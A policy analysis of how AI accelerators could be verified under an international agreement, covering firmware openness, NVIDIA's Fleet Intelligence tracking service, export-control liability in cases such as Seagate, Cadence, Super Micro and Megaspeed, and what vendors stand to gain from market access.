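Vendors can reasonably object that published code shows attackers where to look. In *MJOLNIR* (November 2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues tested how far AI has lowered the cost of searching code for flaws. Their system, Mjolnir, uses AI agents to read each file of a project, debate suspected flaws and try to reproduce those that remain in the project's own test software. They ran it on six codebases from Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project, OpenPRoT, totaling 72,200 lines. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. A scan of Caliptra's main firmware cost between $8 and $180, depending on the AI model.

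The count of 64 includes 37 findings from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware, so some bugs may appear more than once. It also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with another advantage, such as physical access to the chip. Reviewers differed over how to treat these. On the 56 Caliptra findings that more than one maintainer assessed, they agreed only 51% of the time, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the code. Four of the five authors did the work at Google, a founder of Caliptra, so they knew the code well but weren't independent of it.

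The study also suggests how much maintenance the firmware needs. Between April and late October 2026, Caliptra's maintainers fixed 34 security bugs in 37,000 lines of core firmware, about five a month. Five of the bugs received public advisories. MacDonald and colleagues reported the newly found bugs to the projects and are withholding details while maintainers work on fixes. But a flaw in the hardware, or in the permanent code that runs first, stays in every chip already sold.

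Caspia Technologies (2026) claims to have found 10 critical problems and more than 50 serious ones in Caliptra's hardware code. The company was advertising its own analysis tool, so this is weak evidence until the maintainers respond.

Nobody ran the same test on NVIDIA's closed firmware, so none of this shows that closed firmware is safer. Gu and colleagues found unencrypted control data in NVIDIA's confidential computing system without seeing the firmware. An agreement on AI would also have to withstand governments, which can afford to take a closed chip apart. Secrecy probably does more to stop a criminal with a small budget, and the $180 scan has increased that advantage.

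Defenders can run the same scans before the code ships. Three projects already use Mjolnir to check proposed changes, and it examined more than 800 in four months. If a vendor opens a new security block before manufacturing it, outsiders can find flaws in its permanent code while the vendor can still fix them. Opening the permanent code of chips already in data centres could expose flaws that the vendor can't fix, so an agreement that covered only future designs would avoid much of the security risk.

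### Cheaper ways to let outsiders check

A vendor could give verifiers some assurance without publishing its firmware.

| Option | What stays secret | What the verifier gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review | The code, except from the reviewers | A report on one release | Both states must trust the reviewers |
| Escrow | The code, unless a dispute opens it | A copy in safe hands | Possibly nobody has read it |
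| Accredited laboratory | The code and most test details | A certificate against a written standard | Each new version needs more work |
| Open security block | Everything outside the block | Full view of the part that signs | Requires new chips |

Confidential review is already a commercial service. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a scheme called S.A.F.E., in which an approved security firm reads a vendor's code privately and publishes a short report. The report includes a digital fingerprint of the firmware, so a buyer can check that a device runs the version the firm reviewed. Virtium sells a storage drive certified under the scheme, and Caliptra has also gone through it. Huawei has long allowed a similar review at a centre in Britain. For an agreement between the United States and China, each side would want to choose its own reviewers, and NVIDIA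 may be unwilling to show its firmware to a firm that China chose. Joint teams working on computers that never leave the vendor's premises might be acceptable, although reviewers could still remember the vendor's design ideas.

Escrow is a small burden for the vendor, but on its own it gives the verifier little assurance. The holder would at least have to compile the deposited code and check that the result matches the fingerprints on the chips, since the vendor could otherwise deposit different code. Escrow is more useful as protection against a vendor that goes bankrupt or stops cooperating, because the verifier could then use the code to keep the system running.

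Vendors that sell to governments are familiar with accredited laboratories. But NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* for a storage drive, issued under the main international standard for security evaluations, applies only to one version and release in the configuration the laboratory tested. If a chip received new firmware every three months, its certificate would soon no longer apply. China also doesn't belong to the arrangement under which about 30 countries accept one another's certificates, so an agreement would need its own list of laboratories.

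Opening only the security block fits best with what vendors have already done. Petrie and colleagues want the verification processor to be fully open because rival states would have to trust it, but they don't ask the same of the accelerator. Caliptra isn't the only project that could host such a block. I-Connect007 reports that the standards body GlobalPlatform hosts open security designs built for certification in a project called Pavona. Inspectors would still have to take sample chips apart to confirm that the manufactured block matches the published design. They would also need some assurance about the closed firmware that feeds it.

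A workable compromise for new chips might therefore be an open security block and confidential review of the few pieces of closed firmware that supply its measurements. The vendor would keep most of its trade secrets and avoid renegotiating most of its licences. If the block were a ready-made design such as Caliptra and reviews didn't delay launches, E would probably be tens of millions of dollars a year for a large vendor. For chips already in use, a verifier could get copied lists, a second root and confidential review of the firmware, but it would still have to trust the key that NVIDIA burned into the chip.

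## Why a vendor would rather supply its own system

A vendor that already runs its own monitoring system has less to gain from a neutral one. NVIDIA offers its system, Fleet Intelligence, for free, so it wouldn't lose any licence fees to a neutral interface. The system is valuable to NVIDIA because it may satisfy American export officials while leaving NVIDIA in charge of the keys, the software and the data. If it does satisfy them, a neutral interface would open up fewer additional sales, which would reduce M, the market access gained.

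Suppose NVIDIA earns $10 billion a year from customers abroad, and there is a 20% chance that the American government will end those sales if nobody can track the chips. A tracking system that removed this risk would be worth $2 billion a year. If Fleet Intelligence cuts the chance to 5%, NVIDIA already has $1.5 billion of that, and a neutral interface could add at most $0.5 billion. (These figures are invented.)

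At least one reseller sees Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool as a way to win export approvals. New American rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, said the company will adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helps its customers get chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

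### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence consists of a program, called the agent, that the customer installs on each server, and a service that NVIDIA hosts. The agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, activity and errors through NVIDIA's driver, and also monitors the server's processor, disks and network. NVIDIA's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) reports that the agent uses less than 1% of the processor's time and 100 megabytes of memory. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The service shows the customer's whole fleet on a dashboard and warns of failing parts. By default it keeps the data for 365 days, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

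The agent also collects each GPU's attestation, daily or whenever the customer asks, and sends it to another NVIDIA service, which returns a pass or a fail. At general release, attestation worked only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence collects health data from the older H100 but doesn't verify the chip's identity, even though the H100 can produce attestations.

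NVIDIA has said less about how the system determines location. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official told Reuters that the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, and would be about as precise as other internet services (The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). NVIDIA's sample inventory record now includes a city, a country and coordinates for each machine. Customers can also assign each machine to a "compute zone", a label for a region or data centre. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the customer's agent passes this label to the service, so an auditor would need other evidence that it is true. TecnoAndroid (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't specified how it will verify location in audits.

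A delay measurement could provide that evidence. For example, a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out the Chinese mainland. But the chip itself has to sign the reply that the server times. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the timing requests and forward the attestation requests to GPUs in China. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the chip's possible distance from the server would grow by 3,000 kilometres, unless the verifier could subtract the chip's known minimum signing time.

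### From an optional tool to a requirement

American lawmakers were asking for location tracking before NVIDIA announced the product. In 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China, told Reuters that the technology already existed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that semiconductor companies didn't seem to like the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require such tracking.

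In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional software service to help data centres keep their GPUs running. The service became generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the neoclouds Lambda and IREN. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. NVIDIA said the purpose was to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency.

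The requirement was part of a wider compliance programme. NVIDIA created a chief compliance officer post and a national security team, and said it would apply new American rules on remote access to chips worldwide. It will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but gave no total for comparison. NVIDIA's cloud operation alone has hundreds of thousands. Assuming, as a guess, that customers pay about $50,000 for each GPU and its share of the networking, NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter corresponds to about 2.2 million GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would be about four days' sales. The figure also doesn't show how many of the covered chips are outside the United States or how many are new enough for Fleet Intelligence to attest.

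It isn't clear how NVIDIA will enforce the requirement. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company has disclosed no penalties, and TecnoAndroid adds that it has given no start date. NVIDIA could stop supplying a neocloud that refuses, but it would lose sales.

A smuggler can leave the agent off a diverted chip, so auditors would have to look for chips that are missing from the system. Missing chips are easiest to spot if they enrol and later disappear. The service can remove machines that have been offline for a long time, but this setting is off by default, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes say that removed machines still appear in reports. A chip diverted before installation would never appear. To notice that it was missing, an auditor would need a list of the chips each neocloud had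 bought, and those chips may have passed through several companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive as tracing smuggled chips to "our customers' customers' customer".

### What NVIDIA gains by owning the system

NVIDIA says it is requiring Fleet Intelligence in order to combat smuggling. Owning the system also gives NVIDIA several commercial advantages, although the idea that it wanted them is only an inference.

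One reason is that a vendor can change its own system without asking anyone. In version 1.9 of the service, NVIDIA renamed several data fields and kept the old names working for existing users. A standards committee might take months to agree on the same change. NVIDIA also decides who can join. Its *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* describes an application that the company reviews before admitting a customer. A neutral body would take over at least some of these decisions.

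The data may also be valuable. NVIDIA says it gathers anonymous information about faults across its installed chips and plans to use this information to predict failures. A smaller vendor would have fewer failures to learn from. NVIDIA could in principle use the data in sales too. If it knew a neocloud's GPUs were busy almost all the time, it could guess that the neocloud would soon need more and might accept a higher price. NVIDIA hasn't said it does this. Customers can read the agent's code to see what it collects, but they can't see what NVIDIA does with the data once it reaches the service.

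Fleet Intelligence could also influence a later law. As Transformer notes, the Chip Security Act doesn't specify how manufacturers should track their chips. If officials had to define an adequate method, they would probably start with one they had seen work. However, a working product makes it harder for NVIDIA to argue that tracking is impractical. Fleet Intelligence therefore probably makes a legal requirement more likely, but also more likely to suit NVIDIA. NVIDIA benefits overall if it expects Congress to act anyway.

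A law requiring every vendor to run such a service would burden NVIDIA's rivals more than NVIDIA. If the service cost NVIDIA and AMD the same, it would take at least ten times as large a share of AMD's data-centre revenue as of NVIDIA's, judging by their autumn 2025 results. But NVIDIA's licence for the agent lets AMD copy the code, which would reduce the difference. So NVIDIA might benefit from its rivals' higher costs, but it is doubtful that this is why it would rather supply its own system.

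The timing of the November announcement is the best evidence of NVIDIA's motive. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) describes the measures as a response to lawmakers' scrutiny of whether NVIDIA had done enough to prevent diversion. NVIDIA announced them the day before Huang was due to answer questions from House committees. Three days later he cited Fleet Intelligence in the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. Political pressure probably explains why NVIDIA made an optional tool mandatory. There is much less reason to think NVIDIA was trying to head off a neutral interface, since the pressure was about export controls. After the Senate hearing, the Korea Times reported that the Chip Security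 Act still had bipartisan support, so the announcement hadn't ended the pressure.

### Where Fleet Intelligence falls short of a treaty

NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence to monitor its own customers' chips, and a treaty would need much more.

| What a treaty would need | What Fleet Intelligence offers | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity that a rival state can trust | NVIDIA certifies the chip and judges the evidence | Keys and a verifier outside NVIDIA |
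| Evidence for every member state | Support for American audits | Equal access for all members |
| Coverage of every vendor | NVIDIA chips only | A common format for evidence or verdicts |
| Coverage of American data centres | A requirement only for neoclouds abroad | The same duty in every member state |
| A reliable count of computation | Activity readings from the customer's server | Readings signed by the chip |

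NVIDIA's dual role matters most when the inspector comes from a rival state. NVIDIA can sign an inventory report digitally, so an auditor can tell whether a neocloud has edited it. The signature is useful to BIS, which can investigate NVIDIA and punish it for lying, but less useful to a Chinese inspector, who can do neither.

Even friendly governments may want information that the current arrangement doesn't guarantee them. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. NVIDIA has named only BIS as the auditor. A neocloud in Malaysia could download its own reports and give them to the minister, but he would be relying on it to do so.

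The activity readings are also too easy to falsify. In NVIDIA's design, the chip signs its attestation, but the readings of power and activity reach the agent through software on the customer's server. A customer who controls that server could alter the software to report less computation than the chips had done. Export auditors mostly have to worry about dishonest companies, while a treaty verifier would have to worry about a government that helps its own companies cheat and has the resources for a much more careful forgery.

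Finally, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can use chips abroad without importing any. An AI agreement would have to count a large training run against somebody's limit, so verifiers would need to know who rented the chips as well as where they were.

### Feeding a neutral verifier

NVIDIA could reasonably reply that Fleet Intelligence already exists, while a neutral interface doesn't. Fleet Intelligence is free, costs customers very little to run, and helps them with maintenance. A treaty body that started with it wouldn't have to persuade thousands of data-centre operators to install something new.

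Part of the system is already open enough for this. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, sending the data over the network is optional, and the agent can write it to a local file. The agent can also send health data to any server that accepts OpenTelemetry, a widely used open format. With the customer's consent, a treaty body could therefore run its own server and collect the same readings as NVIDIA.

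Attestation would take more work. The treaty body would need to receive the chip's signed evidence directly, rather than NVIDIA's pass-or-fail result. Developers could add most of this to the agent because its code is public, but NVIDIA would have to document the evidence format and accept a second root and copied lists.

Contract terms could still limit a neutral verifier. NVIDIA's terms for a research version of its attestation service forbid customers from using the service's output to develop competing products without written approval. They also let NVIDIA collect the customer's IP address and information that identifies each GPU. If NVIDIA applied similar terms to a treaty verifier, NVIDIA could restrict what the verifier built and see which chips it checked, so an agreement would have to rule out such terms.

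If NVIDIA opened the evidence in this way, it could keep the dashboard, the maintenance business and the fault data, but it would no longer be the sole judge of whether a chip is genuine. That seems a fairly small loss. However, AMD and Huawei might object to a standard built around NVIDIA's format. Standardising only the verdicts at first would avoid some of this dispute.

### Other vendors and independent suppliers

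Other vendors already have some parts of such a system. AMD publishes a program that exports health readings from its Instinct accelerators, and Huawei has a similar one for Ascend. These readings help an operator find faulty chips but don't prove where a chip is. Google runs most of its accelerators in its own data centres, so it knows where they are without a tracking service, but an inspector who relied on its records would be trusting the company under inspection.

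Intel's Trust Authority service lets customers verify a server containing both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. It checks the protected software environment on the processor but relies on NVIDIA's attestation service for a verdict on the GPU. A system of shared verdicts might begin in roughly this way. A treaty body would have to replace each vendor's verifier with one that it controlled.

Independent suppliers would gain more from a neutral standard than the vendors would. These suppliers include monitoring software companies, makers of discrete modules, and developers of open-source verifiers such as Trustee. If four suppliers each wanted to support five vendors' chips, a standard would replace 20 separate connections between products with nine implementations of the standard, one by each supplier and vendor.

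These suppliers are much smaller than NVIDIA and would need paying customers. A treaty body could be one, and governments could create others by requiring independent checks. Without either, a neocloud that runs only NVIDIA chips has little reason to pay for an independent service while NVIDIA's is free.

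## How liability pushes in both directions

Verification data could protect a vendor from penalties or help to convict it. Under American export law, P, the expected penalties avoided net of new liabilities, is probably positive for a vendor that investigates alarms and negative for one that collects the data and ignores it. An international agreement would also expose vendors to claims they don't face today, for example from customers whose chips stop working because of a faulty module.

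### What a vendor answers for today

The main penalties are in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The civil penalty clause doesn't mention intent, so a vendor that ships a chip without a required licence can owe a fine even for an honest mistake. Criminal penalties apply only to someone who acts "willfully", and can reach $1 million per violation, plus up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

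Diversion often falls between the two. If a cloud company in Malaysia buys chips legally and smuggles them into China, the cloud company makes the illegal export, and the vendor generally isn't liable just for having sold it the chips. But the statute also forbids anyone to sell, finance, transport or service an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. So a vendor that learns of the smuggling can't repair the chips already in China, or sell the same customer more chips that it expects to be smuggled too. It's less clear whether sending a firmware update to a smuggled chip counts as servicing it.

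BIS's *Penalties* puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure got no inflation adjustment in 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. For accelerators the second limit matters more, since an order of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would allow a fine of $600 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all, for up to 180 days at a time and without a hearing first, to stop a violation that is under way or imminent. For NVIDIA, half a year without exports would be far worse than any likely fine. BIS would surely hesitate to do that to the largest American chip company, but a small server maker couldn't count on the same restraint.

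The export regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the high-probability test and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the high-probability wording is still in force, and BIS has recently relied on it more. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on what the exporter had reason to know, not just what it actually knew. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* reports a $5.8 million settlement on the same basis, over ordinary parts that ended up in work on unmanned aircraft.

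### How data turns into knowledge

A vendor that can't see where its chips go can often say truthfully that it didn't know about a diversion. Once it receives verification data, its position depends on how reliable the alarms are. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of customers divert chips, and that the system raises an alarm for 90% of diverters and 5% of honest customers. Out of 10,000 customers, 90 diverters and 495 honest customers would set off an alarm, so only 15% of the alarms would be correct. One alarm therefore wouldn't show a high probability of diversion. But if the vendor does nothing and the same customer sets off a second, independent alarm, the probability that the customer is diverting chips rises to 77%.

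False alarms would be common, because a chip without power can't attest. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators that customers often leave computers in their boxes for weeks or months.

The vendor might also receive an alarm that nobody reads. GW Thompson Law, discussing a case in which an outsider had tipped off an exporter, asked whether a message the recipient may never have read is enough to show knowledge. Export Law Blog adds that the regulations don't specify when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. A system that sends thousands of automatic alerts to dozens of people would make both questions harder to answer.

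Data can also create a duty to report. A company that has made statements to the Commerce Department about a licence must correct them in writing as soon as it has information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. This duty covers more sales since new licence rules for Malaysia and four other countries took effect in November 2026. For sales to China, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists certifications about American supply, independent testing, and safeguards on customer identity and remote access to the chips. If activity readings later contradicted one of these certifications, the vendor would probably have to tell the government. The Chip Security Act would add an explicit duty to report.

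Refusing the data also carries legal risk. NVIDIA already offers Fleet Intelligence for free, so a vendor that declined to use anything similar might have trouble explaining why. A prosecutor could argue that declining to track chips is wilful avoidance, though no rule equates the two, and the argument would get stronger as tracking became normal. Vendors already have to investigate their customers. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence wherever the buyer is based.

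### What the data is worth

The expected yearly cost to a vendor can be written as

d × c × [k × F + (1 − k) × L]

where *d* is the chance that a customer diverts a large batch of chips, *c* is the chance that the authorities find out, and *k* is the chance that they can then show that the vendor knew. F is the fine if they succeed, and L is the cost of the investigation if they don't. Suppose the batch is worth $1 billion. F is then at most $2 billion, and L might be $50 million. Every number in the table is also an assumption.

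| | d | c | k | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 20% | 50% | 10% | $24.5 million |
| Data, and the vendor acts on it | 5% | 90% | 10% | $11.0 million |
| Data, and the vendor ignores it | 15% | 90% | 80% | $217.4 million |

P is therefore about $13 million a year for the careful vendor and minus $193 million for the careless one. With *d* at 5% and *c* at 90%, data reduces the expected cost as long as *k* is below about 25%. The profit a careful vendor loses by turning away suspicious customers is subtracted from M instead.

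In a March 2026 letter released by Senator Cotton's office (2026), two sponsors of the Chip Security Act argued that tools against diversion would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind". In this example, that is true only for a vendor whose compliance team has the power to stop a sale. The $13 million gain is also trivial for NVIDIA. A lower chance of a criminal case or an export ban, which the example leaves out, would be worth much more.

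### Seagate, Cadence and Super Micro

In April 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives without a licence. Location data wouldn't have helped, because Seagate knew that the buyer was Huawei and believed that the sales were legal. BIS read the rules for foreign-made products differently. The fine was roughly 27% of the drives' value of about $1.1 billion, though BIS estimated that it was more than twice Seagate's profit on them. If the fine is 27% of sales instead of the legal maximum, the three expected costs in the table fall to $7.2 million, $3.2 million and $30.5 million, but data still helps the careful vendor and hurts the careless one.

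Cadence, a chip-design software company, paid proportionally more. In July 2025 it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving sales of about $45 million to a Chinese military university, and agreed to pay over $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. The university, which bought through an alias, was on the Entity List of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and hid it from the company's compliance staff, but Cadence was still held responsible for what the subsidiary's staff knew. A chip vendor that sent location alarms to a regional sales office would run a similar risk.

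A manufacturer can face penalties even when it sells through distributors. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company whose distributors supplied about $400,000 of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. The settlement included a suspended penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the sales.

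In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers around NVIDIA's chips, along with a sales manager and a contractor. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and repackaged them for China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors say that, to fool inspectors, the contractor and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to transfer serial-number stickers onto them.

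The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the sales manager is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company said after an independent review that its current senior management hadn't known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Shareholders have sued it anyway, accusing it of concealing how much it depended on illegal sales.

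An attestation request would have exposed the dummies, because they had only stickers to identify them and couldn't have signed a nonce. But $510 million of servers allegedly left within a few weeks, so an inspector who had to wait for customers to plug in their chips might have found out too late to stop the shipments. Prosecutors could also have seen from the attestation records when the server maker first had reason to be suspicious.

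### Megaspeed

What NVIDIA knew is at issue in the Megaspeed investigation, although prosecutors haven't accused NVIDIA of a crime. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that imported more than $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, according to the March letter from the Chip Security Act's two sponsors. According to the government's timeline in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to the company. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

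In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say diversion occurred. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that internal documents seen by Reuters record $13.3 billion of contracts for NVIDIA hardware but don't show hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

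Huang testified under oath for NVIDIA before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. His opening remarks, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), rely heavily on what NVIDIA believed. He said he believed NVIDIA had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was smuggling them into China or planned to. He also said that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that NVIDIA was still investigating. Under questioning, he conceded that smugglers do get computers containing NVIDIA chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports his explanation that NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections in which Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let some of its boxes be examined.

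Lawmakers from both parties were unconvinced. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public by saying earlier that NVIDIA had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied misleading them. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as accusing Huang of "a willful blindness". Lawmakers also said that Huang had described NVIDIA's general counsel as responsible for export compliance, but that the general counsel had told them he wasn't. If they are right, it may be hard to establish who at NVIDIA was supposed to act on a warning.

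Mast's phrase resembles the legal test, but he was criticising Huang, not making a legal finding. The Justice Department regards NVIDIA as a witness rather than a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. Huang's statement, even if entirely accurate, wouldn't by itself settle the question of knowledge, because a company can be aware of a high probability of diversion without believing it is happening. If investigators did examine NVIDIA's conduct, they would probably focus on what it had learned before June 2025. Had Megaspeed's chips been reporting their locations, NVIDIA would have a log that could be used as evidence for or against it.

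### Liabilities that a treaty would add

A neutral interface could send the data to an international operator instead of the vendor. The vendor would then know less, and prosecutors would find it hard to accuse it of avoiding facts that it had helped inspectors collect. On liability alone, NVIDIA might therefore prefer a neutral operator to Fleet Intelligence, which sends the data to NVIDIA's own servers. But NVIDIA would lose its early warning of diversion. The operator could make up for this by telling the vendor about a customer once inspectors had confirmed a diversion. The vendor would then receive few alarms, but nearly all of them would be correct.

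The interface would also create risks that have little to do with export law, such as a false report of a breach. If a state shut down a 10,000-chip cluster for a week because of a mistaken reading, the owner would lose about $5 million, assuming it rents out each chip for $3 an hour. If a neutral operator judged the evidence, it would take over much of this risk, and the vendor would be liable only for faulty chips or firmware. But international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. Unless the treaty waived that immunity or created a compensation fund, the owner would bear the loss.

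The loss from the opposite error, a missed breach, is harder to value in money. A state that relied on a clean report while its rival cheated would have lost security, and it would be more likely to ban the vendor's chips than to sue for damages. A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions, would suit this case. The United States has a similar rule, the SAFETY Act of 2002, which caps the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology at the amount of insurance the government requires. A treaty could protect any vendor that followed the specification and disclosed the flaws it knew about. The member states would then bear the risk of a missed breach, which seems reasonable because they would have approved the specification.

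A leak of customer data would be more likely to end in a lawsuit. Activity readings could reveal when an AI company was training a new model, and a customer might blame the vendor whose chips supplied them. The vendor could ask the operator for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay such claims, but the operator could pay only what its budget allowed unless member states guaranteed the rest. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants, and it exempts its organisation from liability when staff breach confidentiality. The vendor could reduce its own risk by having the chip encrypt the readings so that only the operator could read them.

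An outage could be the most expensive accident because a common module might fail everywhere at once. At the same $3 an hour, a fault that stopped a million accelerators would cost their owners $72 million a day. Vendors would try to cap their liability by contract, but such caps don't always hold. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at around $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million, but a judge in Georgia later allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence. When a cap holds, customers bear most of the loss. If the vendor can pass claims on to the module's maker, the maker might go bankrupt, so it would need insurance or a state guarantee.

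Vendors may refuse to take part until an agreement settles these liability questions. Reactor manufacturers had a similar concern about accidents, and since the 1960s international conventions have made the operator of a nuclear plant liable in place of its suppliers. India's 2010 liability law departed from this by letting operators recover some costs from suppliers, and the American companies Westinghouse and General Electric held back from building reactors there, though price was also an obstacle. The analogy is loose, since a failed verification module would do far less damage than a reactor accident.

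A safe harbour could also reduce the export-control risk. The American statute already allows the Commerce Department to reduce a fine when a company has cooperated in disclosing the violation. Congress could go further and provide that an alarm alone doesn't count as knowledge if the vendor reports it within a few days, stops shipments to the customer and investigates. If this reduced *k* to zero for the careful vendor in the earlier example, that vendor's expected cost would fall from $11.0 million to about $2.3 million a year. The government would give up part of its power to punish. Because reporting an alarm takes almost no effort, the public would also bear the risk that a vendor forwarded every alarm without investigating any. The safe harbour should therefore require the vendor to show how it investigated.

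## Market access gained and customers lost

Access to the Chinese market could be NVIDIA's largest reason to accept a neutral interface, but only if Washington and Beijing both allow the sales. NVIDIA would probably lose only a small share of its sales to distrust of the interface. But it now sells so much outside China that losing even 1% of those sales could cancel the gain.

M comes from a bargain in which a government permits sales it would otherwise forbid and the vendor accepts verification in return. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, argues that a government unable to track chips must either restrict exports to whole regions, which encourages buyers there to look for Chinese suppliers, or tolerate smuggling. It argues that tracking would let the government approve more sales. American trade associations reply that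 tracking would make their members less competitive. Both claims could be true, since the first is about M and the second is about T.

### What governments have asked for so far

The oldest arrangement of this kind is Validated End-User status, which BIS introduced in 2007. A foreign company that passes a review can receive approved American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it keeps records and lets American officials visit. Samsung and SK hynix used this status to equip their chip factories in China.

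BIS created a version for data centres in 2024 and expanded it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. JD Supra describes two kinds of status under the expanded version. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world. Companies from most other countries could apply for national status. A company with universal status had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing in the United States and those allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

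Under this programme, the data centre's owner made the promises and accepted the inspections. NVIDIA would have gained sales without changing its chips. A neutral interface would put much more of the work on the vendor, so the vendor would want its own assurance of market access.

NVIDIA had designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, but in April 2025 the American government required a licence for it anyway, and NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and cancelled orders. In August the government agreed to license the H20 and AMD's MI308 in exchange for 15% of the revenue from China, without requiring new evidence about where the chips went. Lawyers questioned whether the revenue share was legal, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

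The terms for selling the H200, a more powerful chip, include a fee and some verification. JD Supra reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January and set a performance limit just above those two chips. A vendor can ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains that the chips incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, so the government collects the fee on import instead of export.

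The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. It doesn't check where they go or what they compute. The H200 terms show that Washington will accept an outside test as a condition of sale, but the test happens once, before export, and a Chinese laboratory can't do it.

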